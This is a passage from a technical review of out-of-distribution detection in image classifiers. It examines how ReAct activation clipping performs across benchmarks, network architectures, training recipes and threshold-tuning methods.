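| ImageNet SSB, easy | Semantic | 80.16 | 79.76 | 79.76 |
| ImageNet SSB, hard | Semantic | 75.01 | 74.96 | 74.99 |
| CUB SSB, easy | Semantic | 88.11 | 88.81 | 88.81 |
| CUB SSB, hard | Semantic | 79.43 | 79.06 | 79.06 |
| ImageNet-C | Covariate | 64.63 | 68.05 | 66.88 |
| ImageNet-R | Covariate | 80.53 | 87.04 | 83.92 |
| Waterbirds, easy | Covariate | 81.65 | 82.49 | 82.48 |
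| Waterbirds, hard | Covariate | 75.33 | 74.60 | 74.55 |

Clipping made almost no difference to the detection of new classes. It lowered AUROC by 1.17 points on ImageNet-C and 3.12 points on ImageNet-R. The images in both datasets still show training classes, so these drops are not a fault in a detector of new classes. But even with ReAct, the detector separated ordinary photographs from ImageNet-R much better than from the hard new classes.

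The results fit the seal explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the SSB scores are suspiciously stable. With a cap at the 90th percentile, some ID and OOD images would swap ranks even if both groups lost the same amount on average, and the AUROC would probably move by more than 0.03 points. The scores more likely stayed stable because the cap was so high that it rarely applied. However, that would not explain the drop on ImageNet-R if the cap and the ID images were the same in both tests. The experiment shows that ReAct did not help on new classes in this setup, but it does not establish why.

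Smaller tests gave similar results. Wang, Vaze and Han trained ResNet-18 networks on some of the classes in CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet and tested them on classes left out of training. Adding ReAct to the energy score changed the AUROC by −0.87 to +0.39 points in four such tests.

They also propose an accuracy measure that rewards a detector for accepting images the classifier labels correctly and rejecting those it would get wrong. A detector is therefore not penalised for accepting a correctly labelled painting. Averaged over all cutoffs, accuracy was 0.661 for MSP, 0.655 for the energy score and 0.641 for the energy score with ReAct, so clipping made the energy score slightly worse by this measure.

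### The ImageNet-OOD study

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, asked whether modern detectors respond more to a change in how images look than to a new class. To keep the images as similar in look to ImageNet-1K as possible, they took new classes from ImageNet-21K, which was collected the same way. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and any broader or narrower categories. They also removed all organisms, because the category tree does not handle them consistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree does not connect the two.

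Yang and colleagues then considered the remaining classes that share a direct parent with an ImageNet-1K class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave". They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the training classes, and another six removing mislabelled images. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no animals, so it cannot test the seal example directly, but many of its classes are closely related to training classes.

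They tested nine detectors with 13 convolutional networks, including ResNets and DenseNets. The table shows the average AUROC in percent. In the last three rows, images that show the training classes in an altered form replace the ordinary in-distribution images. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of all 1,000 classes.

| ID images | OOD images | MSP | Energy score | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | OpenImage-O | 84.6 | 87.6 | 82.7 |
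| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD | 79.8 | 79.9 | 63.4 |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet-OOD | 55.5 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet-OOD | 48.0 | 38.9 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-OOD | 46.4 | 39.9 | 36.9 |

The energy score beat MSP by 3.0 points on OpenImage-O but by only 0.1 points on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beat MSP by a full point and ReAct trailed it by 16.4 points. ReAct also trailed the energy score by 4.9 points on OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set, so closeness to the training classes cannot be the only reason for its poor results. Yang and colleagues used each method's original ImageNet-1K settings, which may not have suited all 13 networks.

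In the last three rows, ReAct usually scores an image of a new class as more familiar than an altered image of a training class. A detector set to catch new classes would therefore also reject many images of training classes. At a cutoff that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, ReAct also rejected 68.0% of the ImageNet-R images that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 61.2% for the energy score and 41.9% for MSP.

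Altered images might simply lie farther from the training set than ImageNet-OOD does. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by distance, calculated every subset's AUROC with a ResNet-50, and fitted a line for each dataset:

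AUROC = α + β × distance

For ReAct, the energy score and ViM (a detector that combines activations with logits), the intercept α was significantly higher for ImageNet-R than for ImageNet-OOD. With the energy score, the 95% confidence intervals were 85.0% to 87.4% for ImageNet-R and about 75.5% to 77.9% for ImageNet-OOD. With MSP, the intervals overlapped. This is good evidence that a change in style affects the newer scores beyond what distance explains, although the intercept summarises the difference well only if the two fitted lines have similar slopes. The lines were less clearly separate for ReAct than for the energy score and ViM.

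For example, all the detectors ranked one photograph of an ostrich above at least 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, but MSP ranked the photograph above 95.3% of those images, the energy score above 83.7%, and ReAct above only 61.4%.

The same study also tested detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random, untrained weights, for which no image is more familiar than any other. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was close to 50%, as expected, but the detectors still flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and treated noisy ones as familiar. Part of their response to an image's appearance therefore doesn't depend on what a network has learned.

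Liang and colleagues have since used ImageNet-OOD as a test set alongside NINCO. Yang and colleagues and Wang, Vaze and Han both found that the energy score separated ImageNet-R from ordinary photographs better than MSP did, but had no such advantage on new classes. Wang, Vaze and Han also found that clipping reduced the response to ImageNet-R, whereas in the tests of Yang and colleagues it made altered images of familiar classes look even less familiar relative to new classes. This last result may come mostly from the new classes. ReAct scored them as much too familiar even against ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs, and that alone would make ImageNet-R look less familiar by comparison.

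## Why the network and its training matter

In the two NINCO studies, ReAct did far better on one ResNet-50 than on another, but the studies also set the clipping threshold differently. In later tests, the networks shared an architecture and differed only in their training recipe, and the threshold was re-tuned, yet ReAct's results still varied enormously. So whether clipping works does not depend on the architecture alone.

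### What the cap relies on

A step called ReLU keeps the penultimate activations of a ResNet-50 from being negative. After clipping, every activation therefore lies between 0 and c. No unit can then add more than c times its weight to a logit, and units with negative weights can only lower it:

zₖ ≤ bₖ + c · Σᵢ max(wₖᵢ, 0)

This limit disappears if activations can be negative, because a strongly negative activation times a negative weight raises the logit. Suppose a class has weights (1, −1) and c = 1. An image with activations (3, 0) has a logit of 3, which clipping cuts to 1. An image with activations (0, −3) also has a logit of 3, but clipping doesn't change it.

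ReAct with the energy score also needs familiar images to have larger logits than unfamiliar ones, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and that probability depends only on the differences between logits. If all the logits of every bird photograph were 5 higher, the loss would be the same, but the energy scores of those photographs would be 5 higher. Training often gives familiar images larger logits as a by-product, but a different training recipe can weaken this tendency.

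Finally, OOD images need outsized activations for the cap to remove, and not every network produces them, as Guglielmo and Masana found.

### What different networks pass to the final layer

The networks in the ReAct tests end in different ways:

| Network | Last steps before the final linear layer | Negative activations? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, DenseNet | ReLU, then an average over image positions | No |
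| MobileNet-v2 | ReLU with a built-in cap of 6, then an average | No |
| BiT | Group normalisation, ReLU, then an average | No |
| EfficientNet, EfficientNetV2 | SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, then an average | Slightly, to about −0.28 |
| ViT, DeiT3, XCiT | Layer normalisation of a summary vector | Yes |
| Swin, SwinV2 | Layer normalisation at each position, then an average | Yes |
| ConvNeXt | An average over positions, then layer normalisation | Yes |

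Layer normalisation rescales an image's vector x using the mean and standard deviation of that vector's own values:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + βᵢ

Subtracting the mean makes some values negative, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall strength of the response. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the vector (4, 2, 1, 1) becomes (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82), and so does the half-strength vector (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5). In ViT and ConvNeXt, the normalised vector goes straight to the final layer, so two images with these vectors get the same logits and the same energy score. In a ResNet-50, halving the penultimate activations would halve every logit, apart from the bias term. Swin averages the normalised vectors before the final layer, which can bring back some differences in strength.

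The NINCO results do not show clipping doing worse on networks that end in layer normalisation, even though their negative activations should make it less effective. Of the 26 networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, 18 end this way. Clipping raised the energy score's AUROC with 14 of those 18 and with six of the other eight. The two largest losses from clipping came from a ResNet-50 and an EfficientNetV2-M, neither of which ends in layer normalisation. The energy score trailed MSP with 14 of the 18 and seven of the other eight, so a weak energy score is not specific to networks that end in layer normalisation either. This comparison is rough because the networks differ in many other ways, but it counts against the idea that negative activations by themselves stop clipping from working.

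ReAct performs poorly on some transformers, including the ViT-B and Swin-T that Zhang and colleagues tested. *One Model, Many Behaviors* adds four ViT-B/16 networks, each trained with a different method using only ImageNet-1K. On these networks, detectors based on distances between activation vectors performed fairly well, while activation-shaping methods did much worse. Neither study isolates the effect of layer normalisation, because transformers also process images differently and are usually trained with heavier augmentation and regularisation than the original ResNet-50.

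### Networks without BatchNorm

Sun and colleagues tested ReAct on ImageNet-1K networks with two alternatives to BatchNorm. Group normalisation (GroupNorm) standardises groups of units using the current image's mean and variance. Weight normalisation (WeightNorm) rescales the network's weights, not its activations. Sun and colleagues attribute the outsized activations in BatchNorm networks to stored statistics from ID images, which neither alternative uses. The table shows the energy score without and with ReAct, in percent.

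| Test set | GroupNorm, FPR95 | GroupNorm, AUROC | WeightNorm, FPR95 | WeightNorm, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 65.38 → 39.45 | 88.45 → 92.95 | 40.71 → 19.73 | 92.52 → 95.91 |
| SUN | 65.11 → 51.57 | 85.52 → 87.90 | 48.07 → 31.39 | 89.39 → 93.21 |
| Places | 65.46 → 52.78 | 84.34 → 87.32 | 50.92 → 42.34 | 87.87 → 88.94 |
| Textures | 69.17 → 62.50 | 83.22 → 81.76 | 61.65 → 13.74 | 80.71 → 96.98 |
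| Average | 66.28 → 51.58 | 85.38 → 87.48 | 50.34 → 26.80 | 87.62 → 93.76 |

Sun and colleagues call ReAct "consistently effective" across these schemes, and FPR95 fell in all eight comparisons. AUROC rose in seven but fell by 1.46 points on Textures with GroupNorm, even though FPR95 improved there by 6.67 points. The detector rejected more texture images at the usual cutoff, but elsewhere in the ranking texture images moved above ID images.

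Much of WeightNorm's average reduction comes from Textures, where FPR95 fell by 48 points. On plants and scenes alone, clipping reduced FPR95 by an average of 17 points with GroupNorm and 15 with WeightNorm, compared with 34 on the BatchNorm ResNet-50. The larger reduction with BatchNorm would make sense if BatchNorm adds to the problem that clipping corrects. But the comparison includes only one network of each kind, so other differences between the networks could be responsible.

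### One architecture, several training recipes

*One Model, Many Behaviors* provides a more controlled test by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same set of photographs. For each network, the study chose ReAct's percentile from six values between 70 and 99, using separate validation images. The differences are therefore unlikely to come from a threshold that suited only the original network.

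Four of the networks were examined more closely. The first used the original training. The second used Mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. The third used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The fourth used TorchVision 2, a recipe that combines Mixup and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the network's weights. The maximum-logit figures below are for the iNaturalist plants, and the ReAct figures appear to be as well.

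| | Original | Mixup | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet-1K (%) | 76.19 | 77.55 | 78.62 | 80.92 |
| Average length of the activation vector (TorchVision 2 = 1) | 2.91 | 2.22 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Share of activations near zero (TorchVision 2 = 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| FPR95, maximum logit (%) | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| FPR95, ReAct (%) | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |

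From left to right, the networks classify more accurately and detect unfamiliar images less well. *One Model, Many Behaviors* attributes ReAct's decline to changes in the activation pattern that clipping exploits. The maximum-logit scores suggest that this is only a partial explanation. ReAct's FPR95 is 14 points below the maximum logit's on the original network, 17 below with Mixup and 12 below with CutMix. Clipping thus seems to help about as much after Mixup or CutMix as before, but the logits are much worse to begin with. ReAct does worse than the maximum logit only with TorchVision 2, where its FPR95 is 11 points higher. These differences are only a rough measure of clipping's effect, because ReAct normally uses the energy score instead of the maximum logit.

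The table is also evidence against the idea that ReAct needs sparse activations, meaning ones that are mostly zero. ReAct worked best on the original network, which has hardly any near-zero activations, and worst on the network with the most. The original network's share of near-zero activations is about a hundredth of TorchVision 2's, so it is at most about 1.5%. ReLU produces many zeros, but each activation here is an average over image positions, which is zero only if every position is zero.

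Sparsity may even make a percentile cap clip a larger share of the activations that aren't near zero. If 80% of activations were near zero, a cap at the 90th percentile would clip half of the rest, compared with about a tenth in the original network. Re-tuning the percentile should have reduced this problem, so clipping too many activations is unlikely to fully explain the TorchVision 2 results.

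### How softened labels affect logits

Label smoothing replaces the usual training target, a probability of 1 for the correct class, with a slightly lower one. With K classes and a smoothing strength ε, the correct class gets 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class gets ε/K. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap between the correct logit and the others:

Best gap = log( (1 − ε + ε/K) / (ε/K) )

With label smoothing, 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the target probabilities are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds the others by log 9,001 = 9.1. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows. Mixup has a similar effect on blended images. If an image is 60% dog and 40% cat, the dog logit should exceed the cat logit by only log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

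Smaller gaps between logits limit how much a clear photograph of a familiar class can stand out from a photograph of an unfamiliar one. This fits the measurements, in which, from Mixup to CutMix to TorchVision 2, the maximum logits covered a narrower range and overlapped more between ID and OOD images. But the formula fixes only the gaps between logits, not their overall level, so it cannot be used to predict how much energy scores will overlap. TorchVision 2 also changes several other things, so the comparison does not show how much of its effect comes from label smoothing.

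Higher accuracy is not the cause either. Across the 56 networks and all 21 detectors, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the original network's 76.19% and to decline very slightly beyond it. ReAct and SCALE were among the detectors that declined most. Yet networks of nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in AUROC. Networks trained with Mixup and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of one image and keeps its label, had accuracies of 77.55% and 77.63%. Their AUROCs, averaged over all the detectors and test sets, were 84.13% and 89.72%. The AugMix network's average was the highest in the study.

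### The ResNet-50 that failed on NINCO

The ResNet-50 on which clipping did the most harm in the NINCO tests came from timm, a public library of trained image models. Its accuracy of 80.4% is too high for the original training recipe, so it was almost certainly trained with a newer one.

A reader cannot tell which from the accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* includes six recipes with accuracies within 0.6 points of that figure, five of them from timm. Their average AUROC over all the detectors ranges from 74.33% to 86.74%. Two of the timm recipes, A1 and A1h, have nearly the same accuracy (80.14% and 80.15%), but their average AUROCs are 84.65% and 75.69%.

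The failure resembles the one with TorchVision 2. In both cases, an accurate ResNet-50 did worse with clipping than without it, and ReAct's FPR95 was close to that of guessing. The training recipe is therefore a plausible cause, but a direct test would apply the same threshold rule to this network and the original ResNet-50, on the same images.

### Augmentation without a general decline

Newer augmentation did not always harm ReAct in Zhang and colleagues' tests of six ResNet-50 networks trained with augmentation. All values are AUROC in percent.

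| Training | MSP, near-OOD | ReAct, near-OOD | ReAct, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.02 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| AugMix | 77.49 | 79.94 | 93.70 |
| PixMix (blends in fractals and other patterns) | 76.86 | 79.12 | 91.59 |
| DeepAugment (distorts images with a neural network) | 76.67 | 78.43 | 92.12 |
| RandAugment (random standard edits) | 76.60 | 78.30 | 93.50 |
| RegMixup (Mixup alongside ordinary images) | 77.04 | 77.68 | 92.45 |
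| StyleAugment (repaints images in other styles) | 75.78 | 76.70 | 91.88 |

Five of the six training methods improved ReAct on near-OOD images, but five of the six made it worse on far-OOD images. PixMix, for example, raised AUROC by 1.7 points on near-OOD images and lowered it by 2.1 points on far-OOD images. AugMix was the only method that did not lower far-OOD AUROC, which stayed the same while near-OOD AUROC rose by 2.56 points.

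More than half of AugMix's near-OOD gain also appeared with MSP, which uses no clipping and rose by 1.47 points. The comparison leaves out the plain energy score, so AugMix may have improved the logits, made clipping more effective, or both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied images makes a network rely less on features that happen to accompany a class, so OOD images activate it less, but they did not measure activations to check this. Each row represents a single network, so a difference of less than a point could be due to chance.

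Blending images and labels does not always do much harm. RegMixup lowered ReAct's score on far-OOD images by 1.2 points. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the RegMixup network averaged 88.14% over all detectors, four points above the Mixup network. RegMixup may do better than Mixup because it also keeps ordinary images in training.

### Mixup and outlier exposure on CIFAR-10

Wang, Vaze and Han trained networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including outlier exposure. This method adds other images to the training set and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. The table gives accuracy and the average AUROC over six OOD sets, in percent. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

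| Network | Training | Accuracy | Energy score | With ReAct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary, 200 epochs | 95.45 | 94.53 | 93.46 | −1.07 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary, 100 epochs | 92.27 | 85.14 | 87.76 | +2.62 |
| ResNet-18 | Mixup | 95.81 | 83.48 | 85.79 | +2.31 |
| ResNet-18 | Outlier exposure, 300,000 random images | 94.16 | 98.57 | 84.51 | −14.06 |
| ResNet-18 | Outlier exposure, its inventors' settings | 94.77 | 87.54 | 90.72 | +3.18 |
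| ResNet-18 | Outlier exposure, YFCC-15M photographs | 95.47 | 97.44 | 97.46 | +0.02 |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 95.43 | 94.30 | 85.61 | −8.69 |
| DenseNet-121 | Outlier exposure, 300,000 random images | 94.82 | 98.78 | 83.87 | −14.91 |

Mixup shows the same pattern here as on ImageNet-1K, damaging the logits before clipping is applied. It lowered the energy score's AUROC by 11 points, from 94.53% to 83.48%, and clipping recovered about two of those points. MSP's AUROC fell less, from 93.41% to 87.82%.

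The effect was much larger for outlier exposure with 300,000 random images. Without clipping, the energy score separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly, and clipping lowered the result by 14 points. A plausible reason is that outlier exposure makes the largest activation in the last layers a good sign of familiarity, as Wang, Vaze and Han's plots suggest, and a cap erases differences between large activations. But outlier exposure alone cannot explain the loss, because the other two ResNet-18 networks trained with it lost nothing.

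The size of the drop is also doubtful. On one of the six sets, LSUN-Crop, clipping reportedly cut AUROC from 99.02% to 73.88%. The study also reports an OSCR of 93.41% for the same detector and set. OSCR counts an ID image only if it passes the cutoff and the classifier labels it correctly, so it cannot exceed AUROC when both use the same scores. Either the two figures come from different runs or clipping thresholds, or one of them is wrong.

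On ImageNet-1K, clipping made new classes harder to detect after outlier exposure. With YFCC-15M as the extra images, it lowered the energy score's AUROC from 81.50% to 71.24% on the easier held-out classes and from 74.33% to 73.26% on the harder ones. With Places, the drop was between one and two points on each. Without outlier exposure, clipping changed almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, ReAct had almost no effect after outlier exposure with YFCC-15M.

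Wang, Vaze and Han suggest that ReAct helps little when a classifier is already strong. The two ordinary ResNet-18 runs fit this, since ReAct helped the less accurate network and slightly hurt the other. But it also helped the Mixup network, which was the most accurate of all. In this table, how well the energy score worked without clipping predicts ReAct's effect better than accuracy does. ReAct improved every network whose energy score was below 90%, and it harmed or barely changed every one above 94%. Weak detectors have more room to improve, but the pattern does not hold on NINCO, where clipping made DeiT3-B-384's already weak energy score worse.

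Networks trained on the same schedule can still differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution images. The 100-epoch run follows the schedule that Sun and colleagues used for their ResNet-18, but their energy-score AUROC on the same six datasets was 93.57%, eight points higher.

### Weighing architecture against recipe

ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 both use ReLU and BatchNorm, and their accuracies are nearly equal. Yet after ordinary training, clipping lowered detection performance by about 1 point for ResNet-18 and almost 9 for DenseNet-121. So architecture matters even between networks whose penultimate activations have the same basic properties. ReAct can still help DenseNet-121, as it did on the standard benchmark.

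Changing how a network is trained can reverse the effect of clipping, even when the architecture stays the same. On NINCO, clipping helped an EfficientNetV2-M trained only on ImageNet-1K but harmed one pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Clipping harmed DeiT3-B-384 without this pretraining but helped it with the pretraining, so pretraining does not consistently help or hurt ReAct.

The evidence for an effect of the training recipe is stronger than the evidence for an effect of architecture, because the ResNet-50 comparison keeps both the architecture and the training photographs fixed. None of these studies trains many architectures with a single recipe on ImageNet-1K, so the separate effect of architecture remains unmeasured. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the pairing of network and detector accounts for 21% of the variation in AUROC, rising to about 34% when the near-OOD images are excluded. Most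 pairings score low on near-OOD images, which hides much of the difference between good and bad pairings.

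## Choosing the clipping threshold

The clipping threshold is ReAct's only setting, and a developer must choose it before seeing the unfamiliar images that ReAct will be used to detect. A wide range of thresholds works well on some networks, but on others a poor threshold worsens detection by more than the best one could improve it.

### Caps that are too high or too low

A cap above every activation changes nothing. If the cap is below every activation, all of them become c, and the logit for class k is

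zₖ = bₖ + c · Σᵢ wₖᵢ

Nothing in this formula depends on the image, so every image gets the same label and the same score. A useful cap lies between these extremes. Sun and colleagues tried seven percentiles with ResNet-50 and averaged the results over the four test sets of the standard benchmark:

| Percentile p | Threshold c | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
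| No clipping | ∞ | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations gives more than three fifths of the best AUROC gain. AUROC stays within a point of its peak from p = 85 to p = 95, so a rough choice of p is good enough on this network. Below p = 85, AUROC falls quickly, and at p = 65 it is 12 points lower than without clipping.

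At p = 65, the network still labels 67% of ID images correctly, so detection degrades before classification does. This makes sense because a label depends only on which logit is largest, while the energy score also depends on how large it is. The cap at p = 65 is 0.50, which removes the difference between strong and moderate responses but preserves much of the pattern of which units respond. At p = 10, nine tenths of the activations in ID images are clipped to the same value, 0.06, so most of that pattern is lost too, and accuracy drops to 1.22%.

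The measure used for tuning can also affect which percentile is chosen. FPR95 is almost the same at p = 65 and p = 10, but AUROC differs by nearly 17 points. Sun and colleagues chose their percentile by FPR95, while most later studies use AUROC.

### The same percentile on different networks

The percentile determines how many activations ReAct clips, but not how much it removes from them. Suppose two networks both have a mean activation of 0.5 on ID images. In the first, activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, they follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a long tail of large ones.

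| | Even spread | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at p = 90 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Share of activations clipped | 10% | 10% |
| Share of total activation removed | 1% | 10% |
| Percentile that would remove 1% | 90 | 99 |
| Percentile that would remove 10% | 68 | 90 |

In the first network, the clipped activations lie between 0.9 and 1 and lose 0.05 on average. They are a tenth of all activations, so the mean falls by 0.005, or 1%. In the second network, the clipped activations lose 0.5 on average, so the mean falls by 0.05, or 10%. If the largest activations provide much of the evidence for a class, clipping at the same percentile harms the second network far more.

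Copying the threshold itself from one network to another is no safer. A cap of 1.0 would clip none of the activations in the first network and 13.5% of them in the second.

The ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues used resembles the second network. Its 99th percentile activation is 2.25 times its 90th, compared with exactly 2 times in an exponential distribution. They kept p = 90 for MobileNet-v2 and the CIFAR networks, whose activations may be distributed differently.

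Even a cautious percentile can hurt detection. Clipping at p = 99 improved it on the original ResNet-50 but made it much worse on the ResNet-50 that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested.

### Different test sets favour different caps

Wang, Vaze and Han found that ReAct was highly sensitive to the clipping percentile, and that the best percentile was different for each test set, even on a single network. Some of their test sets came from other datasets, and others were made of classes left out of training. They recommend the maximum logit or the energy score partly because neither needs a clipping threshold.

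Mondal and colleagues tuned ReAct on the same CIFAR-100 networks in two ways, once with random noise and once with held-out training classes. The noise-tuned threshold gave a better AUROC on Textures (84.95% against 81.57%) but a much worse one on handwritten digits (66.34% against 77.28%). Both are far-OOD sets, so even a developer who expected only far-OOD images could not have known which threshold to choose.

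A deployed detector uses one clipping threshold for all images, and its developer has to choose that threshold using a substitute for the images the detector will receive. A score obtained with the best percentile for each test set is therefore an upper bound on what the deployed detector could score on that set.

### Tuning without the test images

In 2021, Sun and colleagues used Gaussian noise as a substitute for real out-of-distribution images, drawing every pixel from a normal distribution. Noise is easy to generate and contains no objects, so it cannot overlap with a test set. They used it to choose p = 90, which also performed best of the seven percentiles on the four real test sets.

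There are many kinds of noise, however, and Mondal and colleagues found that the noise level significantly affected the result. Hassan and colleagues, whose detector also has a clipping percentile, added Gaussian noise to in-distribution photographs instead. This tunes the detector on covariate shift, although the detector is meant to find new classes.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tune on real photographs. For ImageNet classifiers, they set aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O and 5,000 ID images, and keep the setting with the highest AUROC on them. They require that the OOD classes used for tuning do not appear among the test classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adopts the same separation and warns that earlier studies sometimes tuned on test samples, which can inflate results.

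Hassan and colleagues object that this procedure assumes access to OOD images, which a developer may not have. Another problem is that the tuning images share a source with some of the test images, although their classes differ. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of that dataset is one of the benchmark's three far-OOD test sets. For the CIFAR classifiers, the tuning images come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the remaining classes make up one of the two near-OOD test sets.

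Mondal and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the classifier's own training data:

1. Choose some training classes at random and train a copy of the network without them.
2. Treat the held-out classes as OOD and the others as ID, and draw equal numbers of images from each group.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes, and search for the threshold with the highest average AUROC across the copies.
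4. Do the same for different numbers of held-out classes, and keep the number whose threshold does best on freshly drawn images.
5. Apply that threshold to the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

Enough classes must be held out to show what unfamiliar images might look like, but not so many that the copies no longer resemble the original network. The number hardly mattered for ReAct with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. As the number of held-out classes varied between 50 and 300, AUROC ranged from 81.39% to 81.76% on NINCO and from 94.23% to 95.05% on iNaturalist.

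With five random choices for each of six sizes, this procedure requires training 30 extra ImageNet networks to set one number. It also loses one of ReAct's main advantages, that ReAct works on a trained network as it is.

### Whether easy stand-ins favour easy tests

Tuning on random noise might favour far-OOD images, since noise looks nothing like a training image. Tuning on held-out classes might favour near-OOD images, since a held-out dog breed, for example, may closely resemble the breeds that remain. The table compares both methods with OpenOOD's tuning on real photographs and with the unclipped energy score. All values are AUROC in percent.

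| Training data | OOD group | No clipping | Tuned on noise | Tuned on outside photographs | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 75.89 | 77.55 | 77.38 | 77.44 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 89.47 | 93.58 | 93.67 | 92.64 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 82.50 | 80.72 | 81.87 | 82.50 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.86 | 92.78 | 92.31 | 90.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.91 | 73.54 | 80.77 | 80.52 |
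| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.77 | 78.39 | 80.39 | 80.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.58 | 87.05 | 87.11 | 87.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.21 | 90.39 | 90.42 | 90.97 |

The unclipped scores and those for outside photographs come from Zhang and colleagues. The noise figures are averages of the results that Mondal and colleagues give for each test set. The two studies report identical classification accuracies, so they almost certainly used the same networks.

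The ImageNet-200 results fit the prediction. Tuning the threshold on noise gives the best far-OOD result and the worst near-OOD result, tuning on held-out classes gives the reverse, and tuning on OpenImage-O falls in between. But the SSB-hard score after tuning on noise had a standard deviation of 2.81 points across training runs, so the near-OOD difference could be due to chance. With held-out classes the standard deviation was only 0.02 points, which is a practical advantage.

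The other networks fit this pattern less well. On ImageNet-1K, the three tuning methods were within 0.2 points of each other on near-OOD images, and tuning on held-out classes lowered far-OOD performance by a point. On CIFAR-100, tuning on noise gave the worst results for both groups, and it left ReAct more than seven points below the unclipped energy score on near-OOD images. One possible reason is that a very low cap can separate noise from photographs while erasing differences between photographs. This loss would not show up during tuning, because the OOD set used there contains no photographs.

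Choosing the threshold with easily detected stand-ins for out-of-distribution images can favour easy test sets, but the greater danger is a threshold that works badly on almost every test set. Noise worked well as a stand-in on the ResNet-50 for which Sun and colleagues introduced it. On MobileNet-v2, however, Mondal and colleagues got a lower AUROC on all five test sets when they chose the threshold with noise than when they used held-out classes.

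### What tuning can gain on near-OOD images

On three of the four training sets in the table, no tuning method raised ReAct's near-OOD AUROC above that of the unclipped energy score. The best results were 0.14 points lower on CIFAR-100, 0.05 lower on CIFAR-10 and equal on ImageNet-200. MSP scored higher than both on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. Clipping helped only on ImageNet-1K, by at most 1.7 points.

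When the threshold is chosen using held-out classes, ReAct's scores on ImageNet-200 are within 0.03 points of the unclipped scores for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The simplest explanation is that the search selected a threshold so high that it clips almost no activations. That would make sense when the held-out classes stand in for near-OOD images, but it also loses the two points that clipping can gain on far-OOD images.

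Tuning can therefore prevent a collapse like the one on CIFAR-100, provided that the search includes the option of not clipping. Sun and colleagues tried percentiles only up to 99. *One Model, Many Behaviors* used the same upper limit, and ReAct did worse there than the maximum logit on the TorchVision 2 network even after tuning. Turning off clipping would probably have removed most of that gap.

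None of the tuning methods in the table used the near-OOD test images, so they may have missed a better cap. Wang, Vaze and Han came closer to testing whether one exists. In their small-scale comparisons, they averaged ReAct's results over five settings chosen near the best ones. With ordinary training, ReAct still changed the energy score's AUROC by less than a point on held-out classes. The single best setting could give a somewhat larger gain than the average, but probably not a dramatic one.

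A competition entry by Feng, Chao and colleagues (2024), *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)*, is a counterexample. The task was to separate ImageNet-1K images from images of new classes in ImageNet-21K. They used EVA-CLIP, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and scored images by MSP with the logits divided by 1.1. Adding ReAct raised AUROC from 76% to 79%, left FPR95 at 63% and lowered accuracy from 87% to 86%.

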